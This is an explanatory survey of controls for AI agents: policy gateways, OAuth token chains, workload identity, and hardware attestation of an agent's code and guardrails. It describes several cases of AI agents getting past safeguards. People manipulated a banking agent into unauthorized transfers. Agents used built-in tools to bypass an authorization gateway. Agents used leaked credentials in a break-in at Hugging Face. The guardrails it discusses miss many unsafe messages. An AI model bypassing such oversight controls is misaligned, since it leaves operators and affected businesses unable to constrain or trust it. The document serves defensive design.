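T is the tool call, including its name, parameters and context. P is the agent's passport, a signed credential that records the agent's identity, its permissions and their limits. The passport also includes an assurance level, which shows how thoroughly somebody has verified the party behind the agent, from a bare declaration up to identity documents and bank statements. Π (the Greek capital pi) is a policy pack, a set of rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. D is the decision, which can be ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE (a human should decide). L is a signed log entry that records the agent, tool, parameters, decision and time.

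The function first denies the call if the passport is not active or doesn't include the requested capability. It then looks for the matching policy pack, denies the call if there isn't one, and compares the passport's assurance level with the pack's minimum. Next it checks the rules one by one and denies the call at the first violation, such as an amount over the limit. If the call passes these checks and the passport requires approval, the function returns ESCALATE. Otherwise it returns ALLOW.

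Uchibeke asks for five properties. The same inputs must always give the same decision, every valid input must produce a decision, and an invalid passport or missing policy must lead to denial. The tool must not run without an ALLOW, and every decision must leave a signed record. The rules can only compare numbers and look items up in lists, so evaluating them always finishes and never requires calling a model.

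Four of these properties follow from the procedure itself, but the rule that no tool runs without an ALLOW depends on the agent's framework, the program around the model, which has to pause before every tool call and request a decision. Uchibeke assumes that the framework does this correctly. The decision can come from a remote service, but the agent's side still enforces it, so a bank that receives a payment request cannot assume that anything checked it. The bank could solve this by refusing any request without a fresh, signed ALLOW for exactly that payment.

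The experiments come from a public contest run by APort, the company Uchibeke founded, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. The contest produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. At the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

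The contest shows how easily people can manipulate a model. In 586 of the 788 attempts at the easiest level, the model agreed to make a transfer and the request reached the policy check, which allowed nearly all of these requests. The hardest level is much weaker evidence for the passport, because its policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. That policy blocks all payments, so the contest doesn't show how well the system separates good payments from bad ones.

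Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The cloud version took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, excluding network latency. That is far slower than Kodathala's figure but still short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

### Three supplier payments

A more ordinary policy has to let some payments through. Suppose a purchasing agent may pay registered suppliers up to €5,000 per payment and €20,000 a day, and anything larger goes to a human. In Uchibeke's notation, T is the proposed payment, P holds the agent's identity and its two limits, and Π holds the rules. Let a be the amount, r the receiving account, R the register of suppliers' accounts and s the total already paid today:

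- If r is not in R, deny.
- If r is in R, and either a > €5,000 or s + a > €20,000, send the payment to a human.
- Otherwise, allow.

The agent has already paid out €9,000 today when it proposes three payments in turn.

| Proposed payment | Account on the register? | Within €5,000? | Day's total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3,200 to a registered supplier | Yes | Yes | €12,200 | Allow |
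| €3,200 to a new account named in a forged invoice | No | Not checked | Not checked | Deny |
| €7,500 to a registered supplier | Yes | No | €19,700 | Ask a human |

The forged invoice may have fooled the agent, and aiAuthZ's identity check would pass if an employee had signed a genuine message asking the agent to pay the day's invoices. The payment still fails because the server compares the account with the register and ignores the invoice. If a supplier really has changed banks, the server will also refuse the payment until someone at the company confirms the new account, perhaps by calling a number already on file.

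The €7,500 payment needs a person's approval. If it is approved, and approved payments count towards the daily limit, the total reaches €19,700. A further payment of €400 to a registered supplier would then also need a person's approval, because it would bring the total to €20,100. An agent could avoid the first review by splitting €7,500 into two payments of €3,750, but both would still count towards the daily limit.

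The published version of the passport cannot yet run this policy without additions. In Uchibeke's procedure, a rule about the amount can only deny, so it would deny the €7,500 payment outright. The passport's approval setting leads to ESCALATE, but it applies to every call, not just large ones. Uchibeke's implementation also leaves out ESCALATE, so anyone who wants human review has to build it into their application.

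The daily limit raises a different problem because the function evaluates each call separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. It therefore lacks the value of s unless the context in T includes it. If the agent supplies that figure, a confused agent can supply a wrong one, so the payment server has to keep the total itself. A draft of the next version adds running totals. Copies of a gateway also have to share these totals. If two copies each start from €13,000 already spent and each allow another €4,000, the company has paid €21,000. Kodathala gives a similar warning about counters in aiAuthZ.

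Human reviewers stop paying attention when they get too many requests, as people do with Claude's permission prompts. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo has warned about "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of NIST's August post, describes one alternative, a "flight plan". People approve the range of permitted actions in advance, and the system stops an agent that goes outside it. The €5,000 limit works in much the same way, because the reviewer doesn't have to approve routine payments. If a company sets the limit at €50, the reviewer will probably get so many requests that they approve them without checking.

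### When the agent never asks

A gateway only controls the calls that reach it. Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two agent programs but left their built-in tools for running commands, opening files and using the web enabled. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, without going through the gateway. No attacker had to defeat the signatures or the rules, and the gateway's log would show nothing wrong.

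Kodathala offers three remedies, in increasing order of strength. The first is a program that reads the agent's configuration and reports an error if it finds built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. It should run whenever the configuration changes, since one check at installation won't catch a tool that somebody turns on later. The second remedy puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and denies it access to the host machine's files. The agent can still use its own tools, but they cannot reach anything outside.

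The strongest safeguard against an agent bypassing the gateway is a credential broker, which adds the password to a call only after the gateway has authorized it. The agent refers to each password by a name and has no copy of it, so it can't use the password to get around the gateway.

A broker also makes the gateway a more valuable target. Thakker points out that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. If the proxy uses one shared credential for every agent, the receiving service's logs don't show which agent made a request. The proxy therefore needs a separate identity and minimal permissions for each agent, plus a list of permitted destinations.

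A broker also can't control passwords it never held, such as the leaked ones that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, so the resource owner's server should make the final check as well. If the bank itself applies the supplier rule, an agent that bypasses the company's gateway or finds a stray password still has to satisfy that rule. The agent could then get around it only through a flaw in the bank's own software.

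### NIST's tenets and the banks

American standards work has moved in the same direction. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written with co-authors from NIST and the research organisation MITRE, set out NIST's starting blueprint on 27 October. Its ten tenets are summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with humans involved in higher-stakes actions. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot change.

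These tenets cover most of the requirements for a payment server. NIST also holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and that stopping a confused deputy takes several tenets together: delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement. But a company could follow all of this with its own gateway, so the tenets support technical independence more than control by an outside party. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide to help close the gap.

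Banks have acted without waiting for the guide. In November 2026 Hindustan Times reported, citing unnamed banking and industry sources, that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents after the Hugging Face break-in. They were restricting the agents' credentials and the systems they could use, and keeping passwords, activity records and critical security controls out of their reach. Some were also limiting how long an agent could work and how much it could do. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent.

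The banks were also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it has started. They were studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. Switching an agent off can interrupt a bank's work, so banks were testing backup processes for lending, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Prompt revocation depends in practice on these backups, because a bank that cannot process loans without its agent will hesitate to disconnect it.

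For these internal agents, the bank is both the operator and the resource owner, so the controls are technically but not organisationally independent. For outside agents, the bank is only the resource owner. US banks had already been blocking third-party agents from operating inside customers' accounts when JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call, "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in." He cited the risk to clients and to the bank. A bank could use the same power to shut out an agent that a customer had chosen and trusted, including one that might move the customer's savings to a competitor.

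## The case for extending existing identity standards

JPMorgan can block outside agents, but a bank that wants to admit some of them has to know which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. NIST and the OpenID Foundation think the identity standards companies already use can supply most of what this requires, once engineers extend and combine them. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insider's account of one drafting effort, calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards.

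Some companies ignore the standards they already have. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), private equity firms have let AI assistants log in to email and document systems as partners, and insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These reports come from the group's own members, so they don't show how common the practice is. The group's most important recommendation is to give agents their own identities.

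### How an access token works

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Suppose Ana, who works for the furniture maker Northmill, wants agent A to read the company's orders. The agent sends Ana's browser to Northmill's authorization server, the system that issues permissions. Ana logs in, sees what the agent is requesting, and approves it. The server sends the agent a one-time code. The agent proves its own identity, exchanges the code for an access token, and attaches the token to each request to the order database.

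Token exchange, standardised as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another with different permissions or a different recipient. The program sends the authorization server a "subject token", which shows whose authority it is using, and can add an "actor token", which shows who will be acting. The server checks them against its policy and issues a new token. A simplified one might contain:

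```
{
  "iss": "northmill-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-a" },
  "aud": "order-database",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

Here "iss" is the issuer, "sub" is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" is the agent. "aud" names the only server that should accept the token, "scope" lists what the agent may do, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since 1970 (12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026). The order database checks the issuer's signature and then the audience, expiry and scope. If someone deletes the agent's name to make the request look like Ana's own, the signature no longer matches.

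By default, anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires. NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, recommends extensions such as DPoP, which ties a token to a private key. The agent signs each request with that key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

### Identifying the agent itself

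The authorization server also needs a way to recognise agent A. A fixed key in a configuration file works poorly because it identifies nobody in particular and anyone who finds it can use it. SPIFFE software instead checks the running program and gives it a short-lived credential. The credential contains an identifier, made up of a trust domain and a path within it, for a program such as Northmill's purchasing agent. SPIFFE ties each credential to a fresh key and renews it automatically before it expires.

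*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026 draft) describes SPIFFE as widely deployed and mature. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs an identity. Every agent gets exactly one identifier in a newer format called WIMSE, which existing SPIFFE identifiers already fit. As with a credential broker, the language model itself must never have access to the credentials.

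SPIFFE works best where one organisation controls the machines. South notes that an outside company can't see the environment in which somebody else's agent runs, so it has no independent basis for trusting the identifier. Two agents can also run the same model with different instructions and act very differently. The OpenID Foundation group found no existing identity framework that represents this difference.

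### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

MCP originally had no authentication. According to Booth and colleagues, by February 2026 it mainly used OAuth to authorize agents, and its specification followed the draft of OAuth 2.1, an updated version of the standard. An MCP server accepts tokens but should leave issuing them to a separate authorization server. An agent can find out which authorization server protects a tool by reading a description that the tool's server publishes.

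The agent's software may be new to an authorization server. MCP's early solution was dynamic registration, which lets any program sign itself up and receive an identifier. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. In a newer method, the developer hosts a document about the program, and the document's address serves as the program's identifier. The authorization server fetches the document to learn about the program. This connects the program to whoever controls the address, who could still be anyone. In July 2026, Kasselman and colleagues listed both methods as options, and the specification for the newer one was still a draft.

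MCP's authorization rules cover only the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server. If that server passes requests on to a sales database, it needs another credential for the database. In October 2025 South found that companies often wrote their own code for this step. Kasselman and colleagues recommend token exchange and warn against having tools forward the tokens they receive, because a thief who finds a forwarded token in a log could use it for a different request. For services within one system, they suggest passing along a "transaction token", which fixes details such as the amount of a payment and works only for that transaction.

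### A chain across two companies

Suppose Ana now asks agent A to ship order 4417. Agent A finds a quote for €800 from a carrier called Portline and hands the job to Portline's agent B, which calls Portline's booking server. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, recommends that permissions narrow at each step and never exceed what the delegating party is allowed to do.

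| Who is acting | What they may do |
|---|---|
| Ana | Read and change all orders, and book freight up to €50,000 |
| Agent A, for Ana | Read order 4417, and book its freight up to €2,000 |
| Agent B, for Ana through agent A | Book freight for order 4417 up to €800 |
| Agent B, at the booking server | Make one booking for order 4417 up to €800 in the next five minutes |

A plain OAuth scope such as "freight.book" can't express a limit of €800. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured fields for details like this.

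Agent A can't use its Northmill token directly at Portline, which has its own authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend identity chaining, in which agent A trades its token at Northmill's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to Portline's server. If Portline trusts Northmill, Portline's server accepts the grant and issues a token that agent A can use to call agent B. Agent B then exchanges that token for a narrower one to use at the booking server. The final token can list Ana as the subject and agent B as the current actor, with agent A nested inside as an earlier actor.

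The booking server can verify that Portline's authorization server issued the token, that the token is meant for the booking server and has not expired, and that it covers this booking. If the token is tied to a key, the server can also verify that agent B holds the key. But it can't check for itself that Ana delegated anything to agent A. Portline accepted Northmill's statement that she did, and a single signature from Portline covers all the names. South wants the last server to be able to verify the entire path back to the user cryptographically, which ordinary token exchange doesn't allow. Under RFC 8693, servers must also ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, so agent A's name is more useful to an investigator than to the booking server.

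If agent B calls the booking server with its own standing account, the server receives a request from agent B with no record of Ana or agent A. The OpenID Foundation group gives a similar example with four steps, and notes that existing token formats don't represent such a history cleanly. Passing on the full history can also reveal more than necessary, since Portline may not need Ana's name to ship a table. Kasselman and colleagues advise companies to disclose only what the receiving server needs for its decision.

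Ana approved agent A's access, perhaps before anyone knew that agent B would be involved, so her consent may not extend to agent B. An authorization server can ask her again through a standard called CIBA, which sends a request to her phone while the agent waits. Kasselman and colleagues insist on a step like this because an "allow" button in the agent's own window doesn't prove to anyone else that the user agreed. But they concede that CIBA fits poorly when approval is needed in the middle of a task. Their draft also leaves out how a system should turn "ship order 4417" into a list of permissions. If agent A asks for too much at that stage, every later server may work correctly and still enforce limits that are too broad.

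Shared agents make consent harder still. The OpenID Foundation group describes an agent serving a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Should it have only the permissions that all twelve share, or every permission that any of them has? OAuth is designed for one person granting access to one program and has no way to represent the group.

Revocation is the weakest part of the chain. If Ana cancels agent A's access at Northmill, agent B's token from Portline keeps working until it expires, unless Northmill notifies Portline and Portline acts on the notice. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard, provides a common format for these notices, but both companies have to support it. The booking server could check every token with the authorization server before accepting it. This would catch a cancellation that Portline already knows about, but it requires an extra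 call each time.

The usual remedy is to make tokens expire quickly. The OpenID Foundation group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations, though its members have seen agents using tokens that lasted four months. Some newer formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent make a more restricted copy of a token without contacting the issuer. This suits fast-moving chains of agents, but South knows of no clear way to cancel all the copies immediately. South suggests limiting the number of uses, so that a token good for one booking can cause at most one unwanted booking.

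### Do agents need new layers?

*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) argues that extending today's standards is not enough. "OAuth authenticates the container," Sharif writes, meaning that OAuth identifies the registered program but not the agent making decisions inside it. Developers declare a program's permissions in advance, while a language model chooses its actions as it runs. If several agents share one registration, no one can tell from the logs which agent acted, and revoking access for one revokes it for all of them.

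Sharif proposes five layers, each with its own question:

- Identity: who is acting?
- Authorization: may they do this?
- Attestation: who vouches for the claims?
- Evidence: what can others verify independently?
- Trust: should anyone rely on this agent in future?

The layers would work alongside OAuth. An agent would carry a signed "passport" with one of five trust levels, from unsigned to fully audited, and would sign every operation separately. Sharif uses "attestation" for any signed claim and reserves "evidence" for records that anyone can check without trusting their author. For example, agent B's report that it booked the right shipment is attestation, while a signed fingerprint of the exact request and response, chained to earlier ones as in aiAuthZ's log, is evidence.

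Separate signatures from agent A and agent B would improve the Portline chain. An investigator could check what each agent requested without relying on Portline's summary, and neither company could quietly rewrite its part afterwards.

The complaint about containers is less convincing, because it describes the way many companies use OAuth, not a limit of the standard. Kasselman and colleagues give each agent its own identifier, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a separate identity for each running copy. Sharif also surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. That is a dismal figure, but it isn't evidence that existing protections fail, because those servers don't use them. Their owners might also ignore a new framework. Sharif answers that HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic,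 became nearly universal only once browsers and cloud providers enforced it. Platforms could enforce OAuth for agents in the same way.

Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, raises a stronger objection in a comment on NIST's August post. A server that accepts another company's agent also has to trust that company's staff, machines and key management, and those of every further company in the chain. The OpenID Foundation group accepts part of this objection. It says OAuth doesn't specify which issuers a server should trust, and recommends adding OpenID Federation, in which recognised authorities sign statements about organisations and their keys. Both sides therefore agree that tokens alone are not enough, and differ mainly over how much of what is missing needs to be new.

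Neither approach can show that the user wanted an action. If text in an email tricks agent A into changing the delivery address, the agent's token is still valid and its signature on the wrong address is genuine, so the server still needs rules like the supplier register.

### What the IETF has adopted

Sharif's framework is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft. It expires within six months and has no standing as a standard, and the IETF tells readers to cite it only as "work in progress". Two other proposals have the same status. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to record consent and delegation. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), written by an Anthropic employee, is for platforms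 that host many agents for each customer.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, also began as an individual draft. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text but can still change any of it. The July version was meant to be an "informational" document, which would describe good practice without being a standard.

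According to IETF notes from a July meeting, WIMSE has also adopted a more specific draft on mutual TLS, in which the programs at both ends of a connection present certificates. The OAuth working group has taken on the developer-hosted documents that identify programs and is developing transaction tokens. OAuth 2.0 and token exchange are finished standards. Northmill could therefore build its own part of Ana's chain on settled specifications today, but a link to Portline that follows the current advice would depend partly on drafts.

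### NIST's project

NIST wants to test how well these pieces work together. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a laboratory demonstration using commercial products. The candidate standards included OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, along with SCIM, which creates and deletes accounts across many systems at once. All the proposed uses were inside companies: office assistants, security agents and agents that write and deploy software.

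The paper also sought public comment on hard questions, including how a company can give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and who may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 responses in total, according to Biometric Update and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The number shows wide interest but doesn't measure agreement with the approach. NIST has since released a summary of the comments, according to the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

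In the August post, NIST argued that companies were repeating old mistakes by sharing logins, issuing permanent keys and granting broad access. It called today's standards the foundation for future agent protocols. But it acknowledged that methods for carrying narrower permissions along a chain of agents are still developing, and that there may be no standard for deciding when an agent should stop and ask a human.

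Consumer agents are the hardest case. When a customer gives an agent a password, a business may be unable to distinguish the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says the work is in its early phases. Some agents avoid tokens altogether by operating a website through a browser, as a person would. South describes a proposal, Web Bot Auth, that would let the company behind such an agent sign the agent's web requests. A bank could then recognise the company, but the signature wouldn't show what the customer had allowed the agent to do. The concept paper had set public-facing agents aside, but by October NIST was planning demonstrations for consumers as well as companies.

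## The case for attestation of what an agent runs

Suppose Portline's agent B asks Northmill's order database for the delivery address for order 4417. The request carries a valid token that names agent B and Portline, but Northmill can't tell what software is using the token. Portline may have switched to a cheaper model, or an attacker may have rewritten the agent's instructions. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine.

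Supporters of attestation want the server to require proof of the code, model or safeguards behind a request. Northmill can't inspect Portline's machines, and Portline may not want to show its code to a customer. The idea is older than AI agents. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the IETF's description of how such proof works, gives the example of a bank whose systems refuse to deal with any machine not known to be in a good state.

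Companies that sell the technology now make the same case for agents. Intel's Anand Pashupathy wants businesses to have this evidence before an agent opens data, calls a tool or delegates to another agent, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* (2026). OPAQUE (2026), which sells secure computing for AI, cites the Hugging Face break-in and argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls were in force.

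Attestation would have given Hugging Face only partial protection. If its servers had required proof that the caller was running an approved program along with every credential, the leaked credentials would have been useless on their own. But the agents also got in through software flaws, which could have let them avoid the check.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment isolates a program even from the machine's operating system and administrators. Phones use one to protect fingerprint checks. On servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which can hold an agent and its supporting software. The hardware also keeps the program's data secret from the machine's owner.

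RFC 9334 gives names to the parties. The attester, here Portline's machine, produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence. The relying party, here Northmill's database, uses the verifier's judgement to decide whether to grant access. The process has five steps:

1. When Portline's hardware loads agent B's program, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and its configuration. This is the measurement, m.
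2. The verifier sends the machine a fresh nonce, n.
3. The hardware signs both values with a private key, k, that Portline cannot extract: evidence = Sign(k; m, n).
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the key back to the chip's manufacturer, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares m with a list of expected measurements, known as reference values.
5. If everything matches, the verifier signs an attestation result. Northmill's database checks the result against its own rules, then releases the address or refuses.

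If the evidence passes, Northmill knows that the machine started with approved software inside genuine trusted hardware, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Changing even one line of the program changes its hash, so the comparison in step 4 fails.

Under RFC 9334, the database treats the agent as non-compliant by default, so the agent gets no access if the verifier is offline. A good result doesn't guarantee access either. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company may want only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a particular manufacturer. Northmill still needs the token for the same reason, because another carrier could run the same program as Portline and have no involvement in order 4417.

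The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the "passport" model, agent B sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result, and shows that result to each server it visits. In the "background-check" model, agent B gives its evidence to Northmill, which forwards it to the verifier. Passports save time because an agent can reuse one result, but the result may be out of date. Background checks require the verifier to be available for each new piece of evidence, and they may reveal details of Portline's systems to Northmill.

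RFC 9334 also lets one organisation fill several roles. If Portline runs the verifier, it can forge a result even though its agent can't. The check is then technically but not organisationally independent. Northmill avoids this by running the verifier itself or choosing one that is independent of Portline.

Engineers already use attestation to control the release of secrets. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for companies that want to run someone else's private model on their own machines. The model arrives encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only after the machine has proved what it is running. A credential broker could similarly release an agent's password only to an attested program.

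### Fresh evidence and expected values

Without the nonce, Portline could record its evidence today, replace the program tomorrow and keep sending the old recording. RFC 9334 describes two other ways to prevent this. The machine can include a signed timestamp, but many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own, and the clock outside can't be trusted. Alternatively, a separate service can regularly send out a new identifier, and the verifier accepts only evidence that contains a recent one. The verifier then doesn't have to track a nonce for every machine.

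A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be much older, because it describes the program at launch. If agent B started a week ago and has since acquired a new tool, its newly signed evidence can still describe the program as it was last week. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the agent's tools at the start of each session and including them in the measurement. The agent then can't add a tool without starting a new session, and Northmill can see the full list before it grants access. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the idea as speculative, and nobody has deployed it yet.

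The reference values matter as much as the signature, because a hash doesn't show what a program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that an agent with secret code can prove it is running that code, but that this proof alone doesn't convince a stranger that the code is safe. If Portline supplies the reference value for its own agent, Northmill learns only that Portline is running what it said it would run. An attacker who can add a value to the list of reference values can get any program approved.

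Northmill therefore needs the value from a source it trusts. If the code is public, anyone can build the program and compute the hash. If the code is secret, an outside auditor can inspect it and sign a statement that includes the hash, so the audit applies to every machine that attests to the same hash. This statement is a kind of certificate, and is only as good as the auditor's judgement. Either way, somebody has to publish a new hash each time the developer updates the program, which happens often with agents.

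Few businesses could do all this themselves. A draft standard for publishing reference values, listed in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to judge evidence and leaves that work to verifiers. Attestation also needs common formats. The IETF published a format for evidence, the Entity Attestation Token, in 2025, but two specifications for verifiers' results were still drafts in May 2026, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

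TRACE, which OPAQUE developed with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others, combines several of these standards. It produces a signed record of the software an agent ran, the policies that applied and the tools it used. The Linux Foundation took over the specification in August 2026. Developers had downloaded TRACE's reference library almost 135,000 times in ten weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). The download count shows interest, but it doesn't measure how many servers require such records.

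### Proof-of-Guardrail

Portline might be willing to prove that it uses a particular safeguard while keeping the rest of its agent secret. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for this, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They were concerned that a developer might advertise a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls and answers, and then skip it or run a weaker version.

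The developer loads a public program, f, into a trusted execution environment. It contains the guardrail and passes every message to and from the agent through it. The hardware measures f. Only then does the developer load the private agent, as a secret input that the measurement doesn't cover. When a user sends a message x and the agent produces a response r, the program computes:

d = Hash(x, r)

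The hardware signs d together with the measurement of f. The user, who has x and r, recomputes the hash and compares it with d. The user also checks the signature and compares the measurement with one computed from the public code. If all three checks pass, the known guardrail ran when the agent produced this response to this message, and nobody has altered the response since. The user learns nothing about the agent's private instructions.

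Jin and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the trusted environment. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with a changed line of guardrail code, all 100 with a changed byte in the signed document, and all 100 with a changed response. These tests show that the software performs the verification calculations correctly, but they didn't include attacks on the hardware or attempts to make the guardrail produce a wrong result.

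Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. A typical response to one set of test messages took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. Those delays are tolerable in a chat, but the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 instead of $0.0104), because an enclave has to hold the guardrail and all its supporting software in memory. Running an agent all month would cost about $140 instead of $8. The comparison starts from a very small server, so a company that already rents large ones would probably see a smaller increase.

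The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were about safe ones. Its F1 score on unsafe content, which reflects both kinds of error, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. A user could therefore receive harmful content with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it.

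Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety, partly because the guardrail can misclassify. The guardrail also has to be public for users to recognise its hash, so a malicious developer can study it and practise until harmful output gets through. They give the example of a financial news agent that shows a valid proof alongside misleading advice. The private agent might also escape the guardrail from inside, for instance by running its own commands in the enclave. One remedy is to let developers add written instructions, but not code, to the measured program.

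The paper's chat version, a Telegram bot, has a further weakness because it leaves x out of the hash, so the proof covers the response but not the question. A dishonest operator could therefore attach an attested "No" to a question the agent never received. The bot also writes the text to be attested before it writes the reply the user sees. In the paper's sample conversation, about putting $20,000 into a new crypto token, the two texts are worded differently, so the hash of the displayed reply wouldn't match the attested one.

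For permissions, attestation is most promising for guards that the server can't run itself, such as one that traces an outgoing email back to a poisoned calendar invitation. A mail server could accept messages only from agents that prove they run such a guard. Jin and colleagues tested guardrails for content and factual accuracy, so nobody yet knows how well this would work for permission rules.

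### Build, record or conduct

A guardrail is one of several things an agent's operator could prove. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, attest to the agent's build, meaning its model, tools and standing instructions. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, attest to a record of what the agent did. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, attest to whether an agent's conduct fits the job it was given, with a system called AEGIS. Each form of evidence exposes different problems:

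| Problem | Build (ATI) | Record (VET) | Conduct (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator runs a different model from the declared one | Exposed, if the machine reports honestly | Exposed | Hidden, unless the new model is at a forbidden address |
| The operator writes the agent's answer by hand | Hidden | Exposed | Hidden |
| An injected instruction makes the agent open a forbidden file | Hidden | Hidden, because the record is genuine | Exposed |

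In Nguyen and Husain's design, Portline's own certificate authority writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the standing instructions into agent B's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and Northmill compares the report with the token. This reveals unauthorized changes at Portline, but not whether the approved setup was any good, since Portline itself approved it.

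The researchers tested 14 attacks on a simulated group of organisations, using five models. With every check in place, including identity checks and rules on tool calls, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Some values for three of the attacks were inferred, but for the 11 measured at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The attestation checks made the difference in three cases, stopping every attempt to swap the model, replace a tool or rewrite the standing instructions. Without them, nothing stopped the model swap, because the substitute did its job normally and gave no sign of the change.

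The checks barely raised the share of prompt injections stopped, from 51% to 52%, because an injected agent still has the approved model, tools and instructions. Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the whole simulation ran as one process, which compared the values directly. No signed report passed between organisations, and no machine could have sent a false one. The software that Nguyen and Husain released does use signed reports, but the agent's own host produces them, so an operator who controls the host could report the approved model while running another. They suggest hardware attestation as a remedy but haven't built it.

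Grigor and colleagues suspect that the host itself may be dishonest. They cite developers who impersonated their supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. In their system, VET, an Agent Identity Document lists an agent's model and tools, with a method for checking each one. Every output comes with proofs that the listed parts produced it.

For agents that call a model over the internet, the main method is a "Web Proof". A third party, the notary, helps run the encrypted connection between the host and the model's provider, and neither the host nor the notary can complete it alone. The notary never sees the text, but it signs a commitment to the exchange. The host can later reveal the model's answer and hide its password or private instructions, and anyone can check the revealed part against the notary's signature. For public data such as market prices, Grigor and colleagues use a less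 demanding method that sends the traffic through a trusted execution environment, which does see the text.

A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds, compared with 2.0 through the trusted hardware and 2.5 with a Web Proof. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a Web Proof call took 6.6 seconds, because each call resends the whole conversation. The team's trading agent, VeriTrade, took 5.8 seconds to make a proven decision, which is fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally.

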